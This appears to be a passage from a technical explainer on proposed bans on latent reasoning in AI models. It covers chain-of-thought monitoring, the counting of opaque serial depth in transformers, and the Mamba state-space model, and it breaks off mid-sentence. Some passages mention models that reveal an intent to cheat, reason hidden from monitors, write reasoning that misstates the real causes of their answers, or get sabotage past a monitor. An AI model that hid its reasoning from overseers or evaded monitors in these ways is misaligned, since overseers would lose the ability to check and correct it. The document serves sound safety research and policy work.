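# Do State-Space Models, Linear Attention and Memory Modules Count as Recurrence Under a Ban on Latent Reasoning?

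## What a ban on latent reasoning would forbid

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work through hard problems by writing text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this text as further input, but people and other AI systems can read it too, and developers have found explicit statements in it that the model was about to cheat. Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that stays in a model's internal numbers and never becomes text. Long chains of it are often called "neuralese".

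Some AI safety researchers want to forbid or limit model designs that can reason at length in this way. Every language model does a little latent reasoning between one word and the next, so such a rule can only set a limit, and its drafters have to decide which designs exceed it. Proposals usually refer to "recurrence", which roughly means feeding a network's results back into the network. Whether that word picks out the right designs depends on exactly how a model computes.

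### One problem, step by step

A shop has 23 boxes of 12 pens, sells 57 pens, and divides the rest equally among 3 schools. Finding how many pens each school gets takes a multiplication (23 × 12 = 276), a subtraction (276 − 57 = 219) and a division (219 ÷ 3 = 73), in that order, because the subtraction and the division each use the previous result.

A language model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Current frontier models probably have around 100 layers, according to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a September 2026 blog essay from Astral Codex Ten. Each layer takes a token's list of numbers, mixes in information from earlier tokens, does more arithmetic and passes the new list to the next layer. One run through the whole stack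 is called a forward pass and normally produces one new token. The model's hidden state is the internal numbers it carries from one step to the next.

Attention mixes information between tokens. For every token, each layer computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys and draws on the values whose keys match best. The keys and values of past tokens never change, so the model stores them in the KV cache. Each layer reads only its own part of the cache, which was computed from the output of the layers below it. Information can therefore pass from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, but not from higher layers to lower ones. If a result first appears at layer 60, the first 60 layers cannot use it at any later token.

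Suppose the model has to give the answer to the pens problem as its next token. It must compute the product, 276, at some layer, do the subtraction at a higher layer, and do the division at a layer above that. Three steps will probably fit within the model's layers, but three hundred would not. If the model may write first, it writes "23 × 12 = 276", those tokens become input to the first layer, and the model can use all its layers again for the subtraction.

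### Why long reasoning has to come out as text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, makes the safety case for keeping this arrangement. The case rests on the fact that, while a transformer generates text, information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the written tokens. Any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought at some point, and the model depends on its own text as working memory.

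From this they derive what they call the externalized reasoning property, which combines two claims. The first is that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks, which follows from its architecture. The second is that humans can, by default, understand what the model writes there. This claim is weaker because the architecture doesn't guarantee it. It depends on models tending to use words the way people do because they learn from human text, and that tendency could fade as developers train more heavily on whether the final answer is right.

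People with the opposite aim describe the same bottleneck. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write from Google DeepMind and want to get rid of it. They consider a model that has to keep track of a changing situation, so that each new state depends on the last state and the new input:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In a transformer, each new state generally has to be in a higher layer than the one before, until the model runs out of layers. Mozer and his coauthors give the example of a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Asked about footwear, the model gives a sensible answer about river banks. Asked next whether the man will find an ATM at this bank, it answers that he very likely will. Their explanation is that the model identifies the bank as a river bank only partway up its layers (at the sixth, in their drawing), so the lower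 layers start processing the later question without that information and use the more common meaning. They call making a model write such information down a "cop out" and argue for more recurrence.

The "must" in this argument applies only to steps that have to come one after another, and some long tasks need fewer sequential steps than they seem to. For example, one can find out whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s by reading from left to right and updating the answer at each digit. But one can also combine the digits in pairs, then the pairs in fours, and so on, which takes a number of layers equal to the base-2 logarithm of the length, or ten layers for 1,024 digits. Mozer and colleagues note that transformers often learn shortcuts of this kind.

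A model's architecture also cannot guarantee that its chain of thought will reveal dangerous reasoning. Korbak and colleagues concede that a chain of thought may look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays in the model's activations, and that some dangerous acts may not need much reasoning. They expect that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models get better at reasoning without it. The argument therefore establishes only a limit on the length of hidden reasoning in a given architecture, not transparency. A developer can raise that limit all at once by changing the architecture, without any gradual decline that a monitor might notice, which is why Korbak and colleagues list new architectures among the threats.

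Developers have a motive to try latent reasoning because they regard text as a bottleneck. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits of information, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each carries 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. This comparison covers only raw capacity and doesn't measure useful thought.

### Bans, advice and disclosure

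The clearest call for a ban came from a workshop on chain-of-thought monitoring in July 2026. Some researchers there thought that models should, as far as possible, avoid computation that doesn't appear in their chains of thought, and some advocated a ban on recurrent architectures. They worried that recurrence would let a model do open-ended computation without producing tokens, and so let it stop reasoning in text altogether. In an online exchange, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one side would let AI companies use any model that still fails to get sabotage past a monitor, while the other wants an unconditional commitment not to train neuralese models.

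The industry's own guidance is only advisory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published in January by a body that represents leading AI developers, recommends: "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs [chains of thought] for serial reasoning." The recommendation lapses once methods for reading a model's internals give similar insight, and the Forum says other considerations may override it. A company that adopted a latent-reasoning design because it performed much better could claim, with some justification, to have followed this advice.

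In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo ask what would make companies hold to such a preference under pressure. They see a coordination problem in which everyone might gain if all developers kept readable designs, but each developer fears losing to a competitor that does not. Their options include voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, but only a binding rule would amount to a ban. A government could require every sufficiently advanced model to have a monitorable chain of thought. It could also decline to buy models without one, which would discourage such models without prohibiting them.

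Which option is necessary depends on what the three authors call the "monitorability tax", the overall cost to a developer of staying monitorable, which they set against the benefit to society. If the tax is small, companies can agree among themselves. If it is large, even a national law may only push development abroad. No one can measure it until a latent-reasoning model beats the best models that reason in text. When the authors asked an informal sample of technical safety people, the median guess was that neuralese would be ten times as efficient by the time AI matches humans generally, with enormous spread. One of them suspected that anything above about three times would be too much for coordination to withstand, and also worried that a ban which held for a while and then broke could do harm, since developers would pour their accumulated computing power into the newly permitted designs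 all at once. (OpenAI uses the phrase "monitorability tax" more narrowly, for the extra computation it takes to run a smaller model that thinks for longer in place of a larger one that thinks briefly.)

The newest proposal calls for openness from AI companies without restricting what they build. In September 2026, the press had just reported that OpenAI's Astra model runs some of its layers repeatedly, as Hashim (2026) summarizes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. Days later, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). Under this proposal, companies would report how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, let outsiders verify the figures, and publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability.

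### The case for reading the inside instead

One participant in the July workshop, who works on interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent, was not persuaded by the ban. Even reading a prompt involves complex computation in the forward pass, and a chain of thought is a long run of such passes, each of which may do far more than its single token shows. No rule will get all of that computation into text. Several experiments have also shown that models can write reasoning that misstates the real causes of their answers. And developers adopted the chain of thought because it made models more capable, so if less readable reasoning works better, they will probably choose it. The participant thinks the effort should go into better tools for monitoring internal states, which would give a more reliable and complete picture than text can.

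*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares models that reason in text with models that replace the text with a few continuous states. It finds that monitorability depends more on the structure of the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written out. If that holds for large models, latent reasoning reduces monitorability less than supporters of a ban fear, at least when the monitor has access to the model's internals.

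The reply is that such tools are not ready. The Frontier Model Forum says that interpretability methods "do not yet meet this bar", and Korbak and his coauthors think that practical oversight tools will require further research breakthroughs. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) compares the candidates. Activation probes, which are small detectors trained on a model's internal numbers, work without any chain of thought, but they need labeled examples of misbehavior and will likely work poorly on risks that nobody anticipated. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace the circuits inside a network, gives the deepest insight, but it is hard to scale to frontier models and its conclusions are hard to verify. Redwood Research doubts that such methods will ever fully substitute for readable reasoning and expects them to work less well as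 models grow.

The workshop participant conceded much of this and had little confidence that the existing tools would suffice, so the disagreement is more about timing and priorities than about facts. The objection shows that a ban cannot make a model transparent. Watts and Sokol also rate chain-of-thought monitoring as degrading, so a ban might protect something that is already losing value. But the objection does not show that developers can safely give up readable reasoning now. In tests that predate Astra, OpenAI found that monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better in almost every setting than monitoring only actions and final outputs. While the alternatives lag behind, the length of reasoning a design can hide matters a good deal.

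### Three things that go by the name of recurrence

A ban on "recurrent architectures" would need to define "recurrent", because researchers use the word for at least three arrangements. Mozer and colleagues warn that people easily conflate them.

In recurrence over tokens, a layer computes its hidden state at each token from its own hidden state at the previous token, so the state stays at the same depth in the stack. Mamba (2023) works this way, as does linear attention, a family of substitutes for ordinary attention that need less compute. Such a layer saves memory because it keeps a summary of fixed size, whereas a KV cache grows with every token. A rule against this recurrence is hard to draft. Zhu and colleagues count the KV cache itself as a form of hidden state, so a ban on carrying hidden state from token to token, taken literally, would forbid the ordinary transformer.

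Looping over depth means that the model applies the same layers several times to one token before it produces any output. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a four-layer model goes through its second and third layers three times, so the data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. This gives it the same depth as an eight-layer model with no loop, which no one would call recurrent. How much looping matters depends on the number of loops. Mozer and his coauthors point out that a looped model still cannot track a changing state indefinitely, because information still moves only upward through the layers. Each new state needs a higher position in the stack than the last, and looping only makes the stack taller.

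Feedback to earlier layers sends results from late layers back to early ones without passing them through text. Coconut, an experimental method from Meta, takes the last layer's hidden state and feeds it in at the bottom as the next input, where a token would normally go. This creates a route from late layers to early ones, which Korbak and his coauthors said only written tokens provide. If a 100-layer model takes 50 such steps before it writes anything, information can pass through 5,000 layers in a row. Coconut uses the layers of a standard transformer, so an inspector who looked only at the layers would find nothing unusual. The feedback lies in how developers train and run the model.

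The published taxonomies draw different distinctions. Zhu and his coauthors distinguish vertical recurrence, which deepens the computation at a given point in the text, from horizontal recurrence, which carries a state along the text. They classify Coconut as vertical, along with looped transformers. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same division, grouping loops with fed-back vectors and separating both from Mamba. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu sort designs by whether the recurrence runs along depth, along the steps of the input, or along both, and by how many input tokens the model takes in per recurrence step. Their table lists looped transformers under depth, Mamba and linear attention under step, and Coconut under both. That separates Coconut from a loop of fixed length, which is useful for anyone drafting a ban because only Coconut's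 chain grows with every further step.

Even this finer scheme does not measure hidden reasoning. It strictly defines a recurrence step as a dependency that prevents developers from training on all parts of a text in parallel, yet it lists Mamba, which is trained in parallel, among the recurrent designs. The same paper reports that models of Mamba's kind with linear updates can express no more than an ordinary transformer, and states that "the most popular form of recurrence is unable to track state." Zhu and his coauthors had seen no evidence by mid-2025 that recurrence over tokens improves reasoning. A ban based on the label "recurrent" would cover these layers and might miss a transformer that looks ordinary but takes its own hidden states as input.

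Researchers use the term opaque serial depth for the number of operations that must happen one after another between one readable point and the next. This is the quantity that matters for oversight. For Mamba, the delta rule, loops, stored memories and agents that exchange vectors, the question is whether the design increases this depth, whatever its designers call it.

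## The ordinary transformer: how opaque serial depth is counted

Comparing designs by opaque serial depth requires a more exact unit than the layer. A transformer layer contains attention, a small feed-forward network and several normalizations, which rescale a token's numbers to a standard size, and engineers could count these parts as one layer or half a dozen. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind take their unit from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires. They apply it to Gemma 3, a family of ordinary transformers with public code, which makes Gemma 3 a convenient baseline for less conventional designs.

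### Circuits and functions

A circuit is a loop-free diagram of a calculation. Numbers enter on input wires, and each gate performs one simple operation on the numbers it receives and passes the result to later gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two types of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would be the time the calculation takes, so depth counts only steps that have to wait for other steps.

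Suppose a program adds eight numbers in a loop. It performs seven additions, and each one after the first needs the previous result. But a circuit can add the numbers in four pairs, add the four results in two pairs, and then add the last two, which takes three rounds. Both methods compute the same function, apart from rounding, and the depth of that function is three even when a program computes it in a loop. In general, a sum of *n* terms has depth log₂ *n*, rounded up, because each round halves the number of terms.

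The definition of a network's depth accordingly refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here *f* is the network's function, *C* is any circuit of reasonable size that computes *f*, and *P* is any path through *C*. "Reasonable size" means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's number of weights.

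Without the size limit, one could replace any calculation, however long, with a table that lists the right output for every possible input. The table's depth depends only on the length of the input, so a system that reasoned silently for a very long time would count as far shallower than it is. But such tables are enormous, with about a million rows for 20 yes-or-no inputs and about 10³⁰ for 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that other tricks might fit within the limit. They suggest that anyone who bases practical decisions on depth should consider only circuits that experts judge to be natural.

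### From one readable point to the next

For a model that writes many tokens, the DeepMind researchers join all its forward passes into one large circuit, in which each new token feeds into the later passes. They then mark the readable points, such as the prompt and the written tokens. For each marked point, they find the depth of the function that computes it from other marked points. The opaque serial depth of the system is the largest of these depths.

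A transformer that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore has the opaque serial depth of only one forward pass, the one with the longest context. Any longer chain of operations passes through a written token, which resets the count.

The result depends heavily on which points are marked "interpretable", a term with no precise technical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two tests. The first is whether people can use a point's content to answer questions about what the system is doing, though in practice evaluators usually have another language model answer the questions. The second is whether developers trained the point to imitate human writing, with little pressure toward anything else. If they did, its content probably means what a person would take it to mean. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, weakens this argument as applied to the chain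 of thought. The researchers judged that the argument still held for the models of early 2026 but might fail if companies greatly expanded such training.

### From 9 to 4,490

The counting method works backward from each readable output. It adds each operation's own depth to the greatest depth among the operations that feed into it, and stops at readable inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

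| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The four neurons of a layer work at the same time, so the number of neurons affects the depth only through the sums in the next layer.

The same rules apply to Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the family, but the sums are longer. The model has 26 layers and represents each token with 1,152 numbers. A weighted sum over 1,152 numbers has depth 12, with one level for the multiplications and 11 for the additions. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens. Each of these layers has depth 169: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward network, 68 for four normalizations and 2 for adding results back to the token's running list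 of numbers.

In the other 4 layers, attention covers the whole context, which can be 32,768 tokens long. Attention sums over all these tokens twice, and each sum takes 15 levels instead of 9, so the depth of such a layer is 181. Reading in a token and scoring the candidates for the next one add 48:

$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 48 = 4{,}490$$

The figures below are hand counts for the whole family, each at the model's maximum context length, and results from an automatic calculator that the same researchers released.

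| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Much of the extra size goes into longer lists of numbers, and doubling the length of a sum adds just one level. For a transformer with *L* layers, *T* tokens of context and *D* numbers per token, the opaque serial depth is

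$$O(L(\log T + \log D))$$

where *O* means that the depth grows no faster than the expression in parentheses, apart from a constant factor. Layers multiply the depth, while context and width enter only through their logarithms. Extending the context of Gemma 3 1B from 32,768 tokens to about a million would add 40 to its depth, or less than 1 percent.

### What the calculator gets wrong

A careful hand count can take several hours, while the calculator takes seconds. It needs only a design's code, not a trained model, so a developer could run it before committing to a training run. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28 percent too high because it counts steps as they are written in the code, even where a circuit could combine them. For example, code often computes a weighted sum and then adds a constant as a separate step. For six inputs, the calculator counts a depth of 5, but a circuit can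 include the constant in the sum as a seventh term, which reduces the depth to 4.

The error can be far larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, the "experts". At a context of 256,000 tokens, the calculator gives a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, which has no experts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* explains that the code sorts the tokens by expert, so that each expert can process its tokens in one batch, and then restores their order. The calculator counts this sorting, which adds nothing to the true depth because it only saves time and doesn't change the function the model computes.

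Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. They calculated a depth of 4,096 for their test design, which has 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active per token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. However, their design had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they evaluated it at 512 tokens, so the result mainly shows that a model can gain parameters without gaining layers. A rule that relied on the calculator alone might penalize mixture-of-experts models for a sorting routine.

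### NLS depth: a stricter rule and a lower number

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a November 2026 paper by Nathan Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, turns the idea into a measure that companies could report, called NLS ("natural-language-rooted node-separated") depth. NLS depth differs from DeepMind's version in the gates it allows and in its test for what counts as readable.

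A gate may compute any function that takes two 32-bit numbers and returns a third, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. Sheffield and his coauthors prefer a fixed limit because "a fixed power of the number of weights" makes sense only for a series of ever larger networks, not for a single model. The limit is probably about a million times what current frontier models need, but it still rules out lookup tables, since a table with a row for every combination of just three 32-bit numbers would have about 8 × 10²⁸ rows.

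An output counts as natural-language-rooted, and so ends an opaque path, if it meets three conditions:

- **Natural-language initialization.** Before any other training, the model learned to imitate material that people can understand, and its outputs at this point began as samples of such material. Code, images and audio qualify. So does text from other models, even if their chains of thought have become garbled.
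- **No expansion of the output space.** The model uses only tokens whose meanings come from that first stage of training, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning, such as the one that ends a text. Vectors, blends of several tokens and newly invented tokens all fail this condition.
- **No change in the type of data.** Developers have not modified the model to treat its tokens as something other than language. Otherwise, a developer could train one network to encode a model's internal numbers as text and another to decode them, and then present the text as readable reasoning.

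The paper clarifies that developers may not train the model by passing corrections backward through the tokens, as they do between the layers of a network. Such training would turn the tokens into whatever code was most useful for the next step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning breaks none of these conditions, even if it leaves the chain of thought illegible. Redwood Research made this choice so that anyone who knows the design, training recipe and intended use can work out NLS depth before training starts, while a company can still change its plans. The drawback is that a model keeps its low NLS depth even if its written reasoning has turned into gibberish.

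### The same model at 1,954

For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood's method gives a depth of 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490. Part of the gap comes from Redwood's more powerful gates. Gemma's internal numbers have 16 bits, so two of them fit into one 32-bit value, and the first gate in a sum can add four numbers at once. That gate can also multiply the numbers by their weights, because the weights are constants. Together, these savings reduce a weighted sum over 1,152 numbers from 12 levels to 10.

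The rest comes from a better arrangement of the normalizations. To normalize a token's numbers, the model works out their typical size and divides by it. A circuit can work out this size at the same time as the next weighted sum and do the division afterward. Normalizations made up 68 of the 169 levels in DeepMind's count for a layer with a 512-token window, and this removes nearly all of them. In Redwood's count such a layer has a depth of 73, a layer with full attention has 79, and choosing the output token adds 32:

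$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954$$

For a standard transformer, Redwood also gives an approximate formula, in which the logarithms are rounded up:

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,(4\log_2 D + \log_2 T + 17)$$

With 26 layers, 1,152 numbers per token and 32,768 tokens, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. This is only 1 percent above the detailed count because the formula's errors largely cancel. It assumes full attention in every layer and so gives each layer a depth of 76, which is 3 too many for each of the 22 layers with a short window and 3 too few for each of the other 4. It also leaves out the 32 levels at the output.

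The formula is still good enough to show that, in a large model, the number of layers affects depth far more than the width does. A hypothetical transformer with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 numbers per token and a context of about a million tokens would have an NLS depth of about 9,300. Doubling the width would raise this to 9,700, while doubling the number of layers would raise it to 18,600.

Both figures for Gemma 3 1B are correct, because each is the depth of a circuit that computes what the model computes under the stated rules. But a legal limit of 3,000 would forbid this model under DeepMind's count and permit it under Redwood's. A rule would therefore have to specify the gates and the permitted ways of reducing depth, as well as the limit. For models with secret designs, Redwood Research recommends reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method and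 effort for both. That would remove most of the differences between methods.

### How fast depth has grown

Redwood Research finds that NLS depth in open models has risen roughly as the 0.26 power of the number of active parameters, meaning those a model uses for any one token. At that rate, doubling the depth takes about 14 times as many active parameters. DeepMind's hand counts for Gemma 3 fit this pattern fairly well. With a 27-fold increase in size, depth should be 2.4 times as large, and it is actually 2.6 times as large.

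Redwood uses this to forecast how depth will grow. A widely used scaling rule says that active parameters should grow with the square root of training computation, so depth should grow with about the eighth root. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will rise by about 22 percent a year and double every three to four years. The forecast depends on a trend in open models and on a scaling rule that companies need not follow. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. With growth this slow, a rule meant to catch sudden jumps could easily detect a design change that multiplied depth by a hundred, but a change that doubled depth would add only as much as a few years of ordinary growth.

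### Depth is a limit on reasoning, not a measure of it

Most of the 1,954 levels in Gemma 3 1B's NLS depth are rounds of addition inside a sum, so the depth is not a count of the reasoning steps the model can take in a row. An average layer accounts for about 75 levels, and each of the three steps in the pens problem would probably take at least one whole layer. An untrained network has the same depth as a trained one, although it can't reason.

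Hidden reasoning can therefore improve while depth stays the same. Researchers have trained models to do several written steps of reasoning in a single forward pass, and Redwood Research notes that this does not change NLS depth, because the model only uses its existing layers better. Depth can also rise without any improvement in reasoning, since a long series of trivial operations counts as much as the same number of important ones. Redwood considers the high figure for one recent DeepSeek model an example of this flaw in its definition.

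Readable points show the state of a computation at one moment without necessarily explaining it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a text diffusion model, which revises a whole passage at once. Its first draft reads "The answer is 8" and its next reads "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its answer, but not why. A chain of thought usually explains more because it imitates the way people write out their reasoning, but depth counts don't measure this benefit.

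Companies could test hidden reasoning directly by giving models hard problems and making them answer without writing anything first. Redwood wants them to do this too, but the results depend on how the testers prompt or train the model, and a model might not try its hardest. The tests also can't be run until the model exists. Depth can be counted earlier and with less judgment, so it is better suited to a rule about what companies may build.

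### TC0 and NC1

Complexity theorists have studied the limits of transformers more coarsely, by grouping problems into classes according to how the depth they need grows with input length. TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer. These circuits may use "and", "or" and "not" gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow only as a fixed power of the input length. NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

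*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what is known about transformers in these terms. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small constant-depth circuit and joins these circuits together, so a fixed number of layers gives a constant total depth. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved the result for every common form of attention, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended it to levels of precision far higher than those used in practice.

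This agrees with the Gemma count, even though the depth there grows with the logarithm of the context. Averaging over many tokens takes a number of levels proportional to the logarithm of the token count when each gate has two inputs, but a constant number when a gate can take all the inputs at once.

If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most theorists believe, some fairly simple tasks are beyond any such transformer once the input is long enough. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) lists likely candidates, including combining a long series of operations from a non-solvable group. The ways of rearranging five objects form such a group, so one example is working out where five shuffled cups end up after a long list of moves. *Let Me Think!* (2025) adds the task of deciding whether any path connects two points in a network, which rests on a related conjecture. Brown-Cohen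 and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, even logarithmic depth is not enough for planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain.

A long enough written chain of thought removes the limit. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer stays within TC0 if the length of its chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers with an idealized form of attention can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for a manageable problem. This is the formal counterpart of the argument that long serial reasoning has to be written as text.

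These classes can show whether a design's depth stays within their bounds or grows in step with the length of the text, but they cannot set a numerical limit for a rule. A model with 26 layers and one with 10,000 both have constant depth and so fall within TC0, although the second could do far more hidden work on any input of realistic length.

The belief that TC0 is smaller than NC1 also remains unproven. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. It is extremely hard to prove that a problem needs a large or deep circuit. For general circuits, the established results on comparable problems show only that the number of gates must grow in proportion to the size of the input. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two researchers found a possible advance in an OpenAI paper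 from November 2026. The paper argues that checking a list for duplicates takes slightly more gates than that. Independent specialists have not yet confirmed the argument, and it concerns the number of gates, not the depth.

For the same reason, every depth figure for a real model is an upper bound. A circuit of depth 1,954 is enough to show that Gemma 3 1B has an NLS depth of at most 1,954, but showing that no shallower circuit exists would require ruling out every alternative with up to 10²⁶ gates. Under a legal cap on depth, a developer could therefore prove that a model complies by presenting a circuit. A regulator could almost never prove that a model exceeds the cap, so a workable cap would have to put the burden of proof on the developer.

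## Mamba: a recurrence that can be computed in parallel

Mamba is the best-known state-space model, a type of network that replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced it in 2023 as an alternative to the transformer that needs less computation. While Mamba writes, each layer passes its summary from one token to the next as a list of numbers that nobody reads. The rule for updating the summary is so simple that a shallow circuit can compute the result directly from the text, even though this hidden summary makes Mamba look like the kind of model that a ban on recurrence should catch.

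### The state update

Each layer updates its hidden state by the same formula at every token:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Here *x*ₜ is the layer's input for token *t*, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous token, and *h*ₜ is the new hidden state. The transition *A*ₜ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and *B*ₜ sets how it adds the new input. The layer uses another set of numbers, *C*ₜ, to compute its output from the new state.

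Mamba is "selective", meaning that it computes *A*ₜ, *B*ₜ and *C*ₜ from each token. Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers*. The layer first computes a positive step size, Δₜ, from the token. It then sets *A*ₜ = exp(Δₜ*A*), where *A* is a list of learned negative numbers, and scales *B*ₜ by Δₜ. A larger step size makes the layer forget more of the past and give the current token more weight. S4, an older state-space model, uses the same transition for every token.

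In Mamba, *A*ₜ is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own factor and does not mix with the others during the update. The factors are between 0 and 1. If a number is 10, its factor is 0.9, and the token contributes 2, then the new value is 0.9 × 10 + 2 = 11.

When Mamba generates text, it performs this update once per token and needs each state before it can compute the next. After 32,768 tokens, the state has gone through 32,768 updates without being converted to text. Each update takes a multiplication and an addition, so the chain has 65,536 levels, compared with the 4,490 DeepMind counted for the whole of Gemma 3 1B.

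### Eight tokens in three rounds

The chain becomes much shorter if two updates are written as one:

$$h_2 = A_2(A_1 h_0 + B_1 x_1) + B_2 x_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,h_0 + (A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2)$$

Two consecutive updates combine into a single update of the same form, which multiplies the old state by one quantity and adds another. Neither quantity depends on the old state, so a computer can merge the updates for tokens 7 and 8 before computing the state after token 6. It can then merge the merged updates, and so on, in a method called a parallel scan.

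Suppose that the state is a single number that starts at 0, and that its factor is ½ at every token. (In a real layer the factors would vary, but the method would be the same.) The eight tokens add 16, 8, 16, 4, 8, 4, 4 and 6. Updating one token at a time gives the states 16, 16, 24, 16, 16, 12, 10 and finally 11. A scan reaches the same answer in three rounds:

| Round | Tokens merged | Multiply the old state by | Then add |
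|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 1/4 | 16 |
| 1 | 3–4 | 1/4 | 12 |
| 1 | 5–6 | 1/4 | 8 |
| 1 | 7–8 | 1/4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 1/16 | 16 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 1/16 | 10 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 1/256 | 11 |

For tokens 1 and 2, the amount to add is ½ × 16 + 8 = 16. In the last round it is 1/16 × 16 + 10 = 11, which is the final state because the state started at 0.

The layer above needs the state after every token, not just after the eighth. Extra processors can compute the other seven states in the same three rounds by merging overlapping groups of tokens. For token 7, one processor merges tokens 6 and 7 in the first round and extends the group to tokens 4–7 in the second. In the third, it adds tokens 1–3, which another processor has already merged.

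Every round doubles the number of tokens in a group, so 32,768 tokens take 15 rounds. With a multiplication and an addition in each round, the scan has a depth of 30 instead of 65,536. By DeepMind's count, full attention in Gemma 3 1B also uses 30 levels for the context.

### What would break the shortcut

The updates merge because each one uses the old state only by multiplying it by *A*ₜ, which does not depend on that state. Mamba applies its nonlinear functions, such as the exponential in *A*ₜ, either to the layer's input, so it can compute all the factors before the scan starts, or to the layer's output, after the scan has finished.

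Suppose instead that a layer puts the old state itself through a nonlinear function. For example, each update squares the old state and adds the input. Two updates give (*h*₀² + *x*₁)² + *x*₂, which contains the fourth power of *h*₀. Eight updates give its 256th power, because the highest power doubles with every token. The merged formula no longer has the form of a single update, so merging saves nothing.

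### What Mamba cannot track

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that S4 and Mamba, with a fixed number of layers, can solve only problems in TC0, a class defined by constant-depth circuits. Ordinary transformers have the same limit. Many researchers had expected state-space models to follow a changing situation better than transformers because they carry a state, and the proof showed that this was wrong in an important respect.

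Their proof writes out the hidden state as one long sum:

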